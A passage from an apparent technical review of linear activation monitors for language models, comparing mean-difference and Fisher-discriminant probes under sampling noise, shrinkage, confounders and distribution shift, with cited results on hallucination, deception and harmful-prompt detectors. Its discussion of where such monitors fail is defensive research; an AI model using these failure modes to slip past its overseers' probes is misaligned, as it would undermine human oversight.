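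It isn't hard to see how much they add up to. The estimated mean difference is $\hat\delta = \delta + \varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ has covariance $2\Sigma/n$ because each class average contributes $\Sigma/n$. On average, the error doesn't change the gap between the two classes' scores, which stays at about $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. But it adds $\varepsilon^\top\Sigma\,\varepsilon$ to the variance of the score, and the expected value of that term is $\frac{2}{n}\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, where the trace is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. So

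$$\mathrm{SNR}(\hat\delta) \approx \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta + \frac{2}{n}\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}} ,$$

which agrees with a formula that Wang and Jiang give for balanced classes.

Suppose $\Sigma = I$, $d = 4{,}096$ and the true separation is 4. The best SNR is then 4, and the formula becomes $16/\sqrt{16 + 8{,}192/n}$. With 100 examples per class, the SNR is 1.6, which lowers the AUROC from 0.998 to 0.87. With 2,000 per class, the SNR is 3.6. The noise term, $8{,}192/n$, equals the signal term, 16, at 512 examples per class. If the true separation were 2, the two terms would be equal at 2,048 examples per class.

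Fan and Fan propose keeping only the coordinates that differ most clearly between the classes. If the whole difference lay in 100 known coordinates, 100 examples per class would give an SNR of 3.8 instead of 1.6. In practice, the builder has to find those coordinates from the same noisy data, and the method helps much less if the difference is spread across thousands of coordinates.

Unequal variances make the noise worse because squaring the eigenvalues gives most of the weight to the largest. The participation ratio of the eigenvalues $\ell_i$, $(\sum_i \ell_i)^2/\sum_i \ell_i^2$, measures how evenly the variance is spread. It ranges from 1, when one direction holds all the variance, to $d$, when every direction holds the same amount. In the example with 2,000 examples per class, if the average variance and the variance along $\delta$ both stay at 1, reducing the participation ratio from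 4,096 to 400 lowers the SNR from 3.6 to 2.1, and reducing it to 100 lowers the SNR to 1.2. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* reports ratios of 1.4 and 1.17 for the final layers of two GPT-2 models. A mean-difference monitor on activations with ratios that low would be nearly useless unless the builder first normalised them or removed the dominant direction.

### Exact costs at both ends of the shrinkage scale

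Dobriban and Wager calculate what each method achieves when the number of coordinates and the number of examples grow in proportion. They assume that $\delta$ is random, with the same expected size in every coordinate and no relation to $\Sigma$. In terms of SNR, with $2n$ training examples in total, their limits are

$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{mean diff.}} = \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\lVert\delta\rVert^2\,\overline{\ell} + \frac{2d}{n}\,\overline{\ell^2}}}, \qquad \mathrm{SNR}_{\text{Fisher}} = \frac{S^2}{\sqrt{S^2 + \frac{2d}{n}}}\;\sqrt{1-\frac{d}{2n}} ,$$

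where $S$ is the best possible SNR, and $\overline{\ell}$ and $\overline{\ell^2}$ are the averages of the eigenvalues and of their squares. The formula for Fisher's discriminant requires more examples than coordinates. Wang and Jiang derive the same expression for it without assuming that $\delta$ is random.

In Fisher's formula, the fraction accounts for error in estimating the class averages, and the square root accounts for error in estimating the covariance matrix. Estimating the covariance matrix lowers the SNR by 29% when there are twice as many examples as coordinates, and by 70% when there are 10% more examples than coordinates.

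For $\Sigma = I$, Dobriban and Wager also give a formula that covers samples with fewer than $d$ examples. The table shows its results for the earlier example, with 4,096 coordinates and a true separation of 4.

| Examples per class | SNR of the mean difference | SNR of Fisher's discriminant with $\lambda$ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.62 | 1.58 |
| 500 | 2.81 | 2.44 |
| 2,000 | 3.57 | 0.55 |
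| 2,500 | 3.64 | 1.55 |
| 5,000 | 3.81 | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 3.90 | 3.48 |

Fisher's discriminant does worst when the total number of examples is close to the number of coordinates, and it does much better with only a quarter as many examples. Near that point, the smallest estimated variances are tiny but not zero, and dividing by them gives enormous weights to directions that are essentially random. A moderate $\lambda$ prevents most of this loss. When there are as many examples as coordinates, estimating the covariance reduces the SNR by 57% at $\lambda = 0.01$ but only 8% at $\lambda = 1$.

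Learned probes can't improve on the mean difference when variances are equal, because there are no correlations to exploit. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) cites an earlier finding that, for two balanced Gaussian classes, the best penalty is infinitely strong at any sample size, for both the squared loss and the loss that support vector machines use. An infinitely strong penalty gives the mean difference.

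The comparison changes greatly if half of the eigenvalues are 0.1, the other half are 1.9, and $\delta$ is shortened to keep the best SNR at 4. For samples larger than $d$, Fisher's discriminant has the same SNRs as in the table, because its formula depends on the covariance only through $S$. The mean difference reaches an SNR of only 1.02 with 2,500 examples per class, 1.43 with 10,000, and 1.74 with unlimited data. Assuming that $\delta$ is unrelated to $\Sigma$ favours Fisher's discriminant here, because as much of the difference then lies in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones.

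Dobriban and Wager also compare the worst cases of the two methods for a fixed length of $\delta$. If the eigenvalues average 1 and lie between $k_1$ and $k_2$, the mean difference has the better worst case when

$$1 + \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{4} > \left(1-\frac{d}{2n}\right)(k_1+k_2-k_1k_2).$$

With 4,096 coordinates, eigenvalues between 0.1 and 10, and a separation of 4, this holds for samples of up to about 9,100 examples in total. So a builder who knows nothing about the covariance and does not use shrinkage should prefer the mean difference until the sample has more than twice as many examples as there are coordinates.

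There is little reason to avoid shrinkage, though. In one of their simulations, with 500 examples and 500 strongly correlated variables, Fisher's discriminant did badly without shrinkage but could use the correlations with a small positive $\lambda$. In another, two problems had covariance matrices with similar eigenvalue ratios and the same lowest possible error rate of 1%, yet regularised discriminant analysis did far worse on one than on the other. $K$ is therefore a poor guide to how well a shrunken discriminant will do.

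### A test on hallucination monitors

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) test this theory unusually directly in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. They built monitors to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. They gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a mixture of factual and hallucinated answers from three datasets of 4,135 to 20,000 examples each. The monitors read the last token's activation at the best layer, a vector of roughly 4,000 numbers. They standardised the activations, trained on four fifths of each dataset and tested on the rest. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, with the SNR that would give the same AUROC if scores were Gaussian.

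| Monitor | AUROC | Equivalent SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with a strong penalty, on whitened activations | 0.790 | 1.1 |
| Mean difference | 0.834 | 1.4 |
| Fisher's discriminant with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | 0.920 | 2.0 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 | 2.1 |
| Logistic regression with a strong penalty | 0.952 | 2.4 |

Penalised logistic regression beat the mean difference in all nine combinations, by 0.09 to 0.16. The paper labels the mean difference "Fisher" in some of its tables.

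Directions other than the mean difference can help a monitor by cancelling noise, as the second number did in the two-number example, though the paper's title might suggest that the mean difference is enough. Lee and colleagues found that removing the mean-difference direction from the activations reduced detection to chance, with an AUROC of 0.499. But algebra alone nearly guarantees that result for a linear monitor, because the removal leaves both classes with the same average activation, so every direction has an SNR of about zero.

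That kind of noise is probably large in these datasets. Both classes contain answers to the same questions or conversations, so the subject matter varies a lot within each class and has little to do with whether an answer is true. A fitted probe can subtract much of this variation, while the mean difference includes whatever part of it lies along $\delta$. Shrinkage limits the estimation error from this subtraction, and the discriminant with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage closes 73% of the gap between the mean difference and the best probe.

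Noise in the class averages explains much less of the gap. Lee and colleagues split TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, into two halves by question category and computed a mean difference from each. The cosine similarity between the two mean differences was 0.85, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. If the noise in the halves is independent, the estimate from the whole dataset should have a cosine similarity of at least about 0.95 with the true mean difference, so more labelled examples would have improved the mean-difference monitor only modestly.

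The strong penalty corresponds to a moderate amount of shrinkage. Lee and colleagues set the parameter $C$, the inverse of the penalty, to 0.001. Under the usual software convention and the approximation $\lambda = 4\kappa$ from the previous section, this gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.3 to 1.2, depending on dataset size. That is comparable to the average variance, which is 1 after standardising, so the probe corrects for the directions with the highest variance and treats those with low variance much as the mean difference does. On the instruction-tuned versions of the models, strengthening the penalty from $C = 1$ to $C = 0.001$ raised the average AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957.

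Whitening shows what happens without that protection. It rescales the activations so that the estimated variance is the same in every direction, which inflates the quiet directions and the estimation error in them. It also changes what the penalty does. On whitened activations, a strong penalty pulls the weights towards $\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}\hat\delta$, which in the original units is $\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\delta$, or Fisher's discriminant with no shrinkage. The whitened probe is thus the nearest thing in the experiment to the rule in Bickel and Levina's theorem, and it is the only fitted probe in the table that did worse than the mean difference. Two of the three datasets also have training sets of roughly 3,300 and 4,700 examples, close to the number of coordinates, where theory predicts the most damage. (*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) finds a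 benefit from whitening, but for a problem that involves changed data.)

Logistic regression without a penalty did much better than the whitened probe, perhaps because the algorithm stopped before it had moved far from the mean difference. The reason the shrunken discriminant trailed the best probe by 0.032 is less clear. Lee and colleagues suggest that the activations aren't Gaussian, or that the penalty in effect selects useful features. A curved boundary doesn't explain the gap, since a small neural network scored the same 0.952 as logistic regression. Alternatively, the Ledoit–Wolf formula, which isn't designed to maximize AUROC, may have produced the wrong amount of shrinkage.

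Exactly how far the mean difference falls behind is uncertain. The paper's main results give it an average of 0.818 on TruthfulQA, but a separate comparison lists a mean-difference baseline at 0.893 on the same dataset. Unpenalised logistic regression also appears with two scores, 0.928 and 0.950. The test may also overstate how well the fitted probes perform. TruthfulQA has several answers per question, and if answers to the same question ended up in both the training and the test data, a probe could learn to cancel out the content of those questions.

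### Smaller samples and other data

With few labels, the best monitor in Lee and colleagues' experiments was partial least squares, a compromise between the mean difference and a full probe. It starts with the mean difference and then adds a few directions to correct it. With three directions, it beat logistic regression at 200 examples or fewer, but logistic regression did better with 500 or more.

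Fitted directions also did better in other experiments, even with far fewer examples than coordinates. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, with 400 examples, Fisher's discriminant had a higher AUROC than the mean difference in 82 of 102 comparisons and a lower one in five. But most of these were easy problems on which both methods were nearly perfect. The advantage averaged 0.002 on the 54 easiest and 0.117 on the 22 hardest. Logistic regression gave almost the same results. The theory for equal variances doesn't predict this, so the covariance in those hard cases must contain information that helps more than the error in estimating it hurts.

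The benefit of estimating correlations depends on the embedding model as well as the sample size. Qu used at most ten examples per class in most experiments, with 4 to 150 classes. On 4,096-dimensional embeddings from E5-Mistral, a discriminant with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage beat both a tuned linear probe and a nearest-class-average rule in all 16 settings. On embeddings from two models of a different design, with 384 and 1,024 dimensions, a related discriminant generally beat neither. Based on tests, Qu attributes the difference to the embedding model, not the number of dimensions.

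Even when using the covariance helps very little, estimating it without shrinkage can greatly reduce performance. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) built a monitor for harmful prompts that combines a Fisher direction from every layer. They measured its performance by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Replacing the Fisher directions with mean differences lowered F1 by 0.5 to 0.8 points, while keeping the Fisher directions but removing the shrinkage lowered it by up to 27 points when training data were scarce.

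### Mean differences from different datasets

Lee and colleagues also compared the mean differences from their three datasets, all of which are supposed to represent the difference between factual and hallucinated text. The cosine similarities ranged from 0.08 to 0.15 and averaged about 0.12. That is well above the 0.013 they give for random directions, but the vectors are still nearly perpendicular.

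Estimation error can't explain this low similarity between datasets. If the other two datasets are about as noisy as TruthfulQA, correcting for noise would raise the average cosine only from 0.12 to about 0.13. Lee and colleagues think the datasets contain different kinds of hallucination, such as missing knowledge in one and exaggeration of a source in another, and that models represent these differently. The high similarity between the two halves of TruthfulQA fits this explanation, but it would also fit one in which the datasets differ in format and style of false answer, because both halves share those too. Either way, collecting more examples from one dataset would make its mean difference more precise without bringing it much closer to the directions from the others.

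## What a change in the data does to each direction

A monitor keeps its weights when it meets new data. If those data have mean difference $\delta'$ and within-class covariance $\Sigma'$, its SNR becomes

$$\mathrm{SNR}(w) = \frac{w^\top\delta'}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma'w}} .$$

A new covariance matrix changes only the noise. This tends to hurt Fisher's discriminant more than the mean difference, because Fisher's weights are designed to cancel the noise in the training data. A new mean difference changes the gap between the classes and can reverse their order. Either method can then perform better, depending on how much the activations vary in the directions the class averages moved.

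### When correlations change

Suppose again that an activation has two numbers, each with variance 1, and that only the first differs between the classes, by 2. This time the two numbers have a correlation of 0.9 in the training data, so Fisher's direction is $(1, -0.9)$. On new data with correlation $r$, the variance of its score is

$$1 + 0.9^2 - 2(0.9)\,r = 1.81 - 1.8\,r .$$

The mean difference, $(2, 0)$, uses only the first number, so its SNR is 2 regardless of the correlation. The table compares AUROCs and includes regularised discriminant analysis with $\lambda = 1$, which gives the direction $(1, -0.45)$.

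| Correlation in the new data | Fisher | $\lambda = 1$ | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (no change) | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.921 |
| 0.45 | 0.921 | 0.943 | 0.921 |
| 0 | 0.853 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| −0.9 | 0.777 | 0.841 | 0.921 |

Fisher's direction and the mean difference perform equally well when the correlation falls to 0.45, half its training value. Fisher's direction is therefore still the better choice if the correlation weakens only moderately. Setting $\lambda = 1$ lowers the point of equal performance to 0.225, but it also slightly lowers AUROC when the data don't change.

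The change can also make a fixed threshold flag more honest texts. Suppose the builder sets the threshold for Fisher's direction so that it flags 1% of honest texts in the training data. If the correlation drops to 0 and the average score of honest texts stays the same, the standard deviation of the score triples and the same threshold flags 23% of honest texts. The mean-difference monitor still flags 1%.

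Statisticians call the second number a suppressor variable because it helps only by cancelling noise in the first. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, a 2025 paper on explaining classifiers, gives an extreme example in which the second number equals the noise exactly, so the weights $(1, -1)$ recover the signal perfectly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good predictor of the disease still adjusts for age. In a population where blood pressure did not rise with age, the same adjustment would only add error.

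In a language model, the shared noise might come from the topic of a text. If the topics of the new texts affect the two numbers independently, subtracting one from the other adds a second source of noise instead of removing the first.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the two kinds of direction the "pattern" and the "filter". The pattern is the best linear prediction of the activation from the property, and the filter is the best linear prediction of the property from the activation. With two classes and a least-squares fit, the pattern is the mean difference and the filter is Fisher's direction. Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix turns it into a pattern, and *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that the suppressor then gets no weight. If the labels are independent of everything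 else, the pattern depends only on how the activation changes with the property. The filter also depends on everything else that varies in the training data, so more kinds of change in the data can make it out of date.

The mean difference can still lose accuracy when correlations change. For example, if the classes differ by 1 in both numbers, the mean difference is $(1, 1)$ and the variance of its score is $2 + 2r$, where $r$ is the correlation between the numbers. Raising the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5 lowers its AUROC from 0.92 to 0.79. Fisher's direction is also $(1, 1)$ here, so it loses just as much. A change in correlations affects the mean difference only through the variance along its direction, which the builder did not select for being low. Fisher's direction often has a high SNR because the variance along it is unusually low, and most changes to the data will raise that variance.

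The medical experiments of Mishra and colleagues may contain an example. Mishra and colleagues suggest that logistic regression fell behind on clinical notes, which use terse shorthand, because the penalised probe had overfitted to textbook prose. The mean difference also did slightly better when the monitors read the first token of the answer instead of the last token of the question, with an average AUROC of 0.679 across writing styles against 0.652. Either a change in correlations or some kinds of confounder would produce this result.

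### The safest direction when the covariance is uncertain

A builder who expects the covariance to change, but does not know how, can look for the direction with the best worst case. Kim, Magnani and Boyd, in *Robust Fisher Discriminant Analysis*, show how to find it. Suppose that the builder trusts the estimated mean difference $\hat\delta$, but knows only that the true covariance $\Sigma$ lies within a distance $\rho$ of the estimate $\hat\Sigma$. (Distance here is the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries.)

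For a given monitor $w$, the worst covariance is the one that gives its score the most variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every covariance within the allowed distance satisfies

$$w^\top\Sigma w = w^\top\hat\Sigma w + w^\top(\Sigma-\hat\Sigma)w \;\le\; w^\top\hat\Sigma w + \rho\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The matrix $\hat\Sigma + \rho\, ww^\top/\lVert w\rVert^2$ reaches this limit. It puts all the extra variance along the monitor's own direction, where it does the most damage. The worst-case SNR is therefore

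$$\frac{w^\top\hat\delta}{\sqrt{w^\top(\hat\Sigma+\rho I)\,w}} ,$$

which is the ordinary SNR for data with covariance $\hat\Sigma + \rho I$. Fisher's formula gives the direction that maximises it:

$$w = (\hat\Sigma + \rho I)^{-1}\hat\delta .$$

This is regularised discriminant analysis with $\lambda = \rho$, so the adjustment that protects a monitor from estimation error also protects it from a changed covariance. The best direction gets closer to the mean difference as the builder guards against larger changes.

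In the two-number example, a fall in correlation from 0.9 to 0 changes two entries of the covariance matrix by 0.9 each, which moves the matrix a distance of 1.27. Setting $\rho = 1.27$ gives the robust direction $(1, -0.40)$. Its AUROC cannot fall below 0.85 for any covariance within that distance, compared with 0.83 for the mean difference and 0.81 for Fisher's direction. These lower bounds are pessimistic because they also cover changes that make the first number noisier. If only the correlation changes, to 0, the mean difference has a higher AUROC than the robust direction (0.921 against 0.906).

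The derivation assumes that the class averages do not change, and it leaves the builder to choose $\rho$. Kim and colleagues estimated $\rho$ by resampling the training data, and tested the method on two small benchmark datasets with 60 and 34 measurements per example. The robust version did substantially better than ordinary Fisher with small training sets, but the advantage disappeared as the sets grew. Because they split each dataset at random into training and test examples, the experiments test only protection against sampling error. With a very large training set, resampling would give a $\rho$ close to zero even if the monitor were then used on a completely different kind of text. A builder needs data from several kinds of text to estimate how much the covariance changes between them.

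*Domain-Adjusted Regression* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2022) compared the mean and covariance of image classifiers' activations across image sources, such as photographs and drawings. The average covariance of the training sources was quite close to that of a source the classifier had not seen, but the overall mean varied a lot from source to source. A shift in the overall mean moves both classes together, so it can make a threshold inaccurate without changing the AUROC.

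### When a confounder moves the class averages

A confounder contributes to the mean difference in the same way as the property the builder wants to detect. Suppose deceptive texts in the training data happen to be longer than honest ones. The first number in an activation varies with deception and has variance 1, and the second varies with length and has variance 9. The two are uncorrelated, and the training mean difference is $(1, 3)$. Fisher's direction divides each entry by its variance, which gives $(1, 1/3)$.

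If deceptive and honest texts are equally long in the new data, the mean difference there is $(1, 0)$. If the deceptive ones are now shorter, it might be $(1, -3)$. The mean-difference monitor does worse than Fisher's direction in both cases. When the lengths are equal, its mean scores for the two classes differ by 1 and the standard deviation of its score is $\sqrt{1+81}$, or about 9, so its AUROC is only 0.53. Fisher's direction has the same gap but a standard deviation of 1.4, so its AUROC is 0.69.

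The ranking reverses if the confounder lies in a low-variance direction. In the lower half of the table, the second number has a variance of 1/9 and a training difference of 1/3, so on its own it separates the training classes just as well as before.

| Variance of the confounded number | Monitor | Training data | Confounder absent | Confounder reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Fisher | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
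| 9 | Mean difference | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 1/9 | Fisher | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1/9 | Mean difference | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Fisher's direction gives the same results in both halves because it doesn't depend on the units of measurement, and the confounder accounts for 50% of its training gap in each. For the mean difference, the confounder accounts for 90% of the gap when it has high variance and 10% when it has low variance. So the mean difference is riskier than Fisher's direction when the confounder shifts the activations by a large absolute amount, and safer when the shift is small but very consistent.

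Topic, length and style probably cause much of the variation in real activations, which would favour Fisher's direction. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, by Holstege and colleagues, gives some support for this from image classifiers. It also explains why penalised logistic regression has the same weakness as the mean difference. A probe needs less weight on a high-variance direction to change the score by a given amount. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, the penalty for using it is only 1% as large. Whitening equalises the variances, so the penalty no longer favours high-variance directions.

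One test was to tell waterbirds from land birds when most of the waterbirds in the training photographs appear against water. Whitening the activations before fitting a penalised probe raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points over no preparation and 23.6 points over standardising. Whitening also helped when the task was to recognise hair colour and the confounder was gender. It made no clear difference when the task was to tell whether one sentence follows from another and the confounder was negation, perhaps because negation isn't a high-variance feature. The whitened probe did rely less on high-variance directions in that test. None of the tests involved a mean-difference monitor, though a penalty pulls a probe towards the mean-difference direction.

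Fisher's direction can discount a confounder far more effectively if the training data contain some counterexamples. In a simulation by Holstege and colleagues, one coordinate averages 1 or −1 depending on the class, and another averages 5 or −5 depending on an irrelevant attribute. The attribute matches the class in 90% of the training examples. The mean difference is $(2, 8)$, so changing the attribute affects its score 20 times as much as changing the class. Holstege and colleagues also derive a formula for the weights of a whitened probe when noise coordinates outnumber examples. In that case, the probe is Fisher's discriminant with a pseudo-inverse. For the simulation's values, changing the attribute affects the probe's score only 2% as much as changing the class.

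This is possible because the mismatched tenth of the data gives the second number a large variance within each class, so Fisher's formula gives it less weight. If the attribute matched the class in every training example, that extra variance would disappear, and the true Fisher direction would respond equally to the attribute and the class. No method can determine from the labels alone which of two perfectly matched properties the builder meant to detect.

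### Removing confounders with matched pairs

The direct way to keep a confounder out of the mean difference is to make it equal in both classes. Many builders do this with matched pairs, in which the same text appears once with the property and once without it. If $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the two activations from pair $i$, then

$$\hat\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^+ - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^- = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i^+ - x_i^-) .$$

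The ordinary mean difference is thus also the average difference within a pair, so whatever the topic of text $i$ adds to both of its activations cancels out. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) confirms this equality with sets of six, each containing one harmful item and five matched counterparts. The average difference between the harmful item and its own counterparts equaled the difference between the class averages.

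Matching also reduces the sampling error in $\hat\delta$. If topic accounts for 80% of the within-class variance and adds the same amount to both members of a pair, 100 matched pairs give as precise an estimate as 500 unmatched examples per class. Matching does not reduce the noise in the texts that the monitor will later score. Those texts still vary in topic, and any part of that variation that lies along $\delta$ changes a mean-difference monitor's score.

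The procedure needs little data. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs for each behaviour. Each pair puts the same prompt into a shared template, once with the behaviour expressed and once with it suppressed. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) gives an AI agent instructions for building such a direction from 25 pairs of sentences that are identical except for the words that carry the concept. The agent must also vary the sentence structure, professions and subjects between pairs. This variation matters because a concept may change the activations differently in questions and in statements. A direction built only from statements may then not work well on questions, even if the pairs are carefully matched.

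The same name can refer to different methods. *Compositional Unalignment* uses "mass-mean probe" for the mean difference multiplied by the inverse of a lightly shrunk covariance matrix, which behaves more like Fisher's direction under a shift. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* points out that researchers use "difference of means" loosely for several methods, including one that takes the leading principal component of the paired differences and another that uses a single pair.

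Matching removes only the confounders that the two members of a pair share. If deceptive examples always come with an instruction to deceive, the effect of that instruction becomes part of $\delta$. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many existing lie detectors respond to whether the model is complying with its instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) attributes 70.6% of the variance in deception probes' performance to the choice of contrasting instruction and 2.5% to the choice of training data. These problems come from the training examples, so they affect learned probes as well as the mean difference.

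Builders can also use pairs to check whether a finished monitor responds mostly to wording. *CG-Probes* (2026) does this for probes that grade patients' questions on several scales. On two of the scales, changing only the grade moved the probe's score 3.7 and 6.2 times as much as rewording the question without changing its grade. The score moved in the right direction in 94% to 99% of cases.

Pairs that differ only in an irrelevant respect are also useful during training. If the builder rewrites a text in another style, the difference between the two activations shows a direction that the monitor should ignore. *GRIT* (2025) uses such pairs to train classifiers, and bounds the damage from a shift in terms of how far the irrelevant features move and how much weight the classifier gives them. The builder can reduce that weight without knowing what the new data will look like.

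Once good matching has removed a confounder from $\delta$, the main remaining risk is a change in correlations, and the mean difference is usually safer against that. When the data are unmatched and the confounder causes a lot of variation, Fisher's direction is more likely to work, especially if the data include counterexamples.

### What worst-case guarantees cover

The robust derivation held the class averages fixed, but Kim and colleagues' general solution also allows for uncertain averages. The direction it favours depends on how those averages might move.

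Suppose first that the true mean difference could lie up to a distance $\tau$ from $\hat\delta$ in any direction. The worst-case gap between the classes is then $w^\top\hat\delta - \tau\lVert w\rVert$. Repeating the optimisation with this gap gives a direction of the form $(\hat\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\hat\delta$, with $\lambda$ now larger than $\rho$. As $\tau$ approaches the length of $\hat\delta$, the best direction becomes $\hat\delta$ itself, because every other direction could have no gap.

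If the distance the averages can move in each direction is instead proportional to the standard deviation of the activations in that direction, the worst-case gap is $w^\top\hat\delta - \tau\sqrt{w^\top\hat\Sigma w}$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the score shows that every monitor's SNR falls by exactly $\tau$. The ranking of directions doesn't change, so Fisher's direction remains the best if the covariance stays the same. The two halves of the confounder table reflect this difference.

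A better-known result in favour of the mean difference comes from Nora Belrose, in a post for the research group EleutherAI. It concerns editing a model's activations by adding a vector to change what the model does. Suppose the model represents a concept such as truth with a linear function of its activations, $\beta^\top x + \alpha$. The researcher doesn't know $\beta$, and the labels may match the model's concept only roughly. Adding a vector $u$ to the activation changes the function's value by $\beta^\top u$. Belrose asks which $u$ of a given length has the best worst-case effect on that value.

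The only assumption about $\beta$ is that the model's reading would predict the researcher's labels better than a constant guess. Belrose first proves that $\beta^\top\delta$ must then be positive. If it were zero or negative, the average reading would be no higher for true statements than for false ones, and a constant guess would do at least as well under any of the usual loss functions.

So $\beta$ is a positive multiple of $\delta$ plus an unknown vector perpendicular to $\delta$. If $u$ has any component perpendicular to $\delta$, some possible $\beta$ gives the edit an arbitrarily large effect in the wrong direction. Only an edit along $\delta$ always works in the intended direction, so under the theorem the mean difference is the worst-case optimal direction for an edit.

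*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* reports a related result about erasing a concept. Removing the pattern from the activations removes all the linear information about the concept, while removing the filter disables one detector but leaves information that another linear detector can recover.

Neither result shows that the mean difference makes a robust monitor. Belrose's theorem assumes fixed data and an unknown reader inside the model, but under distribution shift the monitor is a known reader applied to unknown data. The same algebra gives a limited guarantee in this setting. If the new mean difference $\delta'$ satisfies $\delta^\top\delta' > 0$, the mean-difference monitor ranks the classes better than chance (for Gaussian scores), and no other direction has this guarantee. But the condition can fail, as it does in the example where the high-variance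 confounder reverses and $\delta^\top\delta' = 1 - 9 = -8$. Even when the condition holds, the monitor may barely beat chance. With the confounder absent, $\delta^\top\delta'$ is 1 and the AUROC is 0.53.

Belrose ends the post by noting that Marks and Tegmark, and Mallen and colleagues, had found mean-difference monitors particularly robust to distribution shift, but leaves the explanation to future work.

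### Comparing a monitor with one built on the new data

Ying and colleagues show that a single number predicts how well a learned probe will transfer. It compares the probe's weights $w$ with the weights $v$ of a reference probe trained on the new data:

$$\mathrm{MCS}(w,v) = \frac{w^\top\Sigma'_{\text{tot}}\,v}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma'_{\text{tot}}\,w}\;\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma'_{\text{tot}}\,v}} .$$

This is the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, or the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. Here $\Sigma'_{\text{tot}}$ is the covariance of all the new activations, from both classes. Ordinary cosine similarity leaves out $\Sigma'_{\text{tot}}$, so it weights all directions equally, including those in which the new activations hardly vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) first reported the relationship, on activations with 8,192 numbers each but fewer than 100 effective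 dimensions.

For each pair of datasets in a group, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on one, measured its AUROC on the other, and compared that AUROC with the similarity. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight-line fit to the similarity accounts for.

| Datasets and model | $R^2$, Mahalanobis cosine | $R^2$, ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.98 | 0.44 |
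| Gender classification, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| General language benchmarks, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Truthfulness, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.99 | 0.66 |

Dropping the correlations between the numbers in an activation from $\Sigma'_{\text{tot}}$, while keeping the variances, lowered $R^2$ from 0.98 to 0.44 on the truthfulness datasets and from 0.94 to 0.002 on the general benchmarks. These correlations therefore matter a great deal for transfer.

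The mathematics behind this is short. Take the reference to be Fisher's direction for the new data, $v = \Sigma'^{-1}\delta'$. Multiplying $v$ by $\Sigma'$ gives back $\delta'$, so the covariance between the two probes' scores is proportional to $w^\top\delta'$, the gap that the transferred probe achieves. Dividing by the standard deviation of its score leaves a quantity that depends only on its SNR, $s$, and on the best possible SNR for the new data. When the latter is large, the similarity is close to

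$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}} ,$$

while the AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt2)$. An SNR of 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives similarities of 0, 0.45, 0.71 and 0.83, and AUROCs of 0.50, 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98. Both curves flatten at about the same rate, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line.

The relationship is much weaker when the reference is a mean difference, with an $R^2$ of 0.79 on the truthfulness data. The covariance between the scores then no longer reduces to the gap. Two monitors can agree closely because both pick up the same noise, such as the topic of each text, even if neither detects lies. Ying and colleagues conclude that the law does not cover mean-difference monitors. That conclusion seems too broad, because their theorem allows the transferred monitor to have any weights. The law should hold for a mean difference from the old data if the reference is a Fisher-type probe.

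The law is limited as a forecasting tool because training the reference probe requires labelled examples of the new data, which a builder could use to measure the AUROC directly. It is more useful for understanding why one monitor transfers and another doesn't.

It also casts doubt on comparisons that use ordinary cosine similarity, though these are still informative about mean differences. In the hallucination experiments of the previous section, mean differences from different datasets had an average cosine similarity of 0.12. If both are scaled to the same length, a mean difference from one dataset would therefore separate the mean scores of another dataset's two classes by only about 12% as much as that dataset's own mean difference does. It would transfer poorly unless its scores were also much less noisy.

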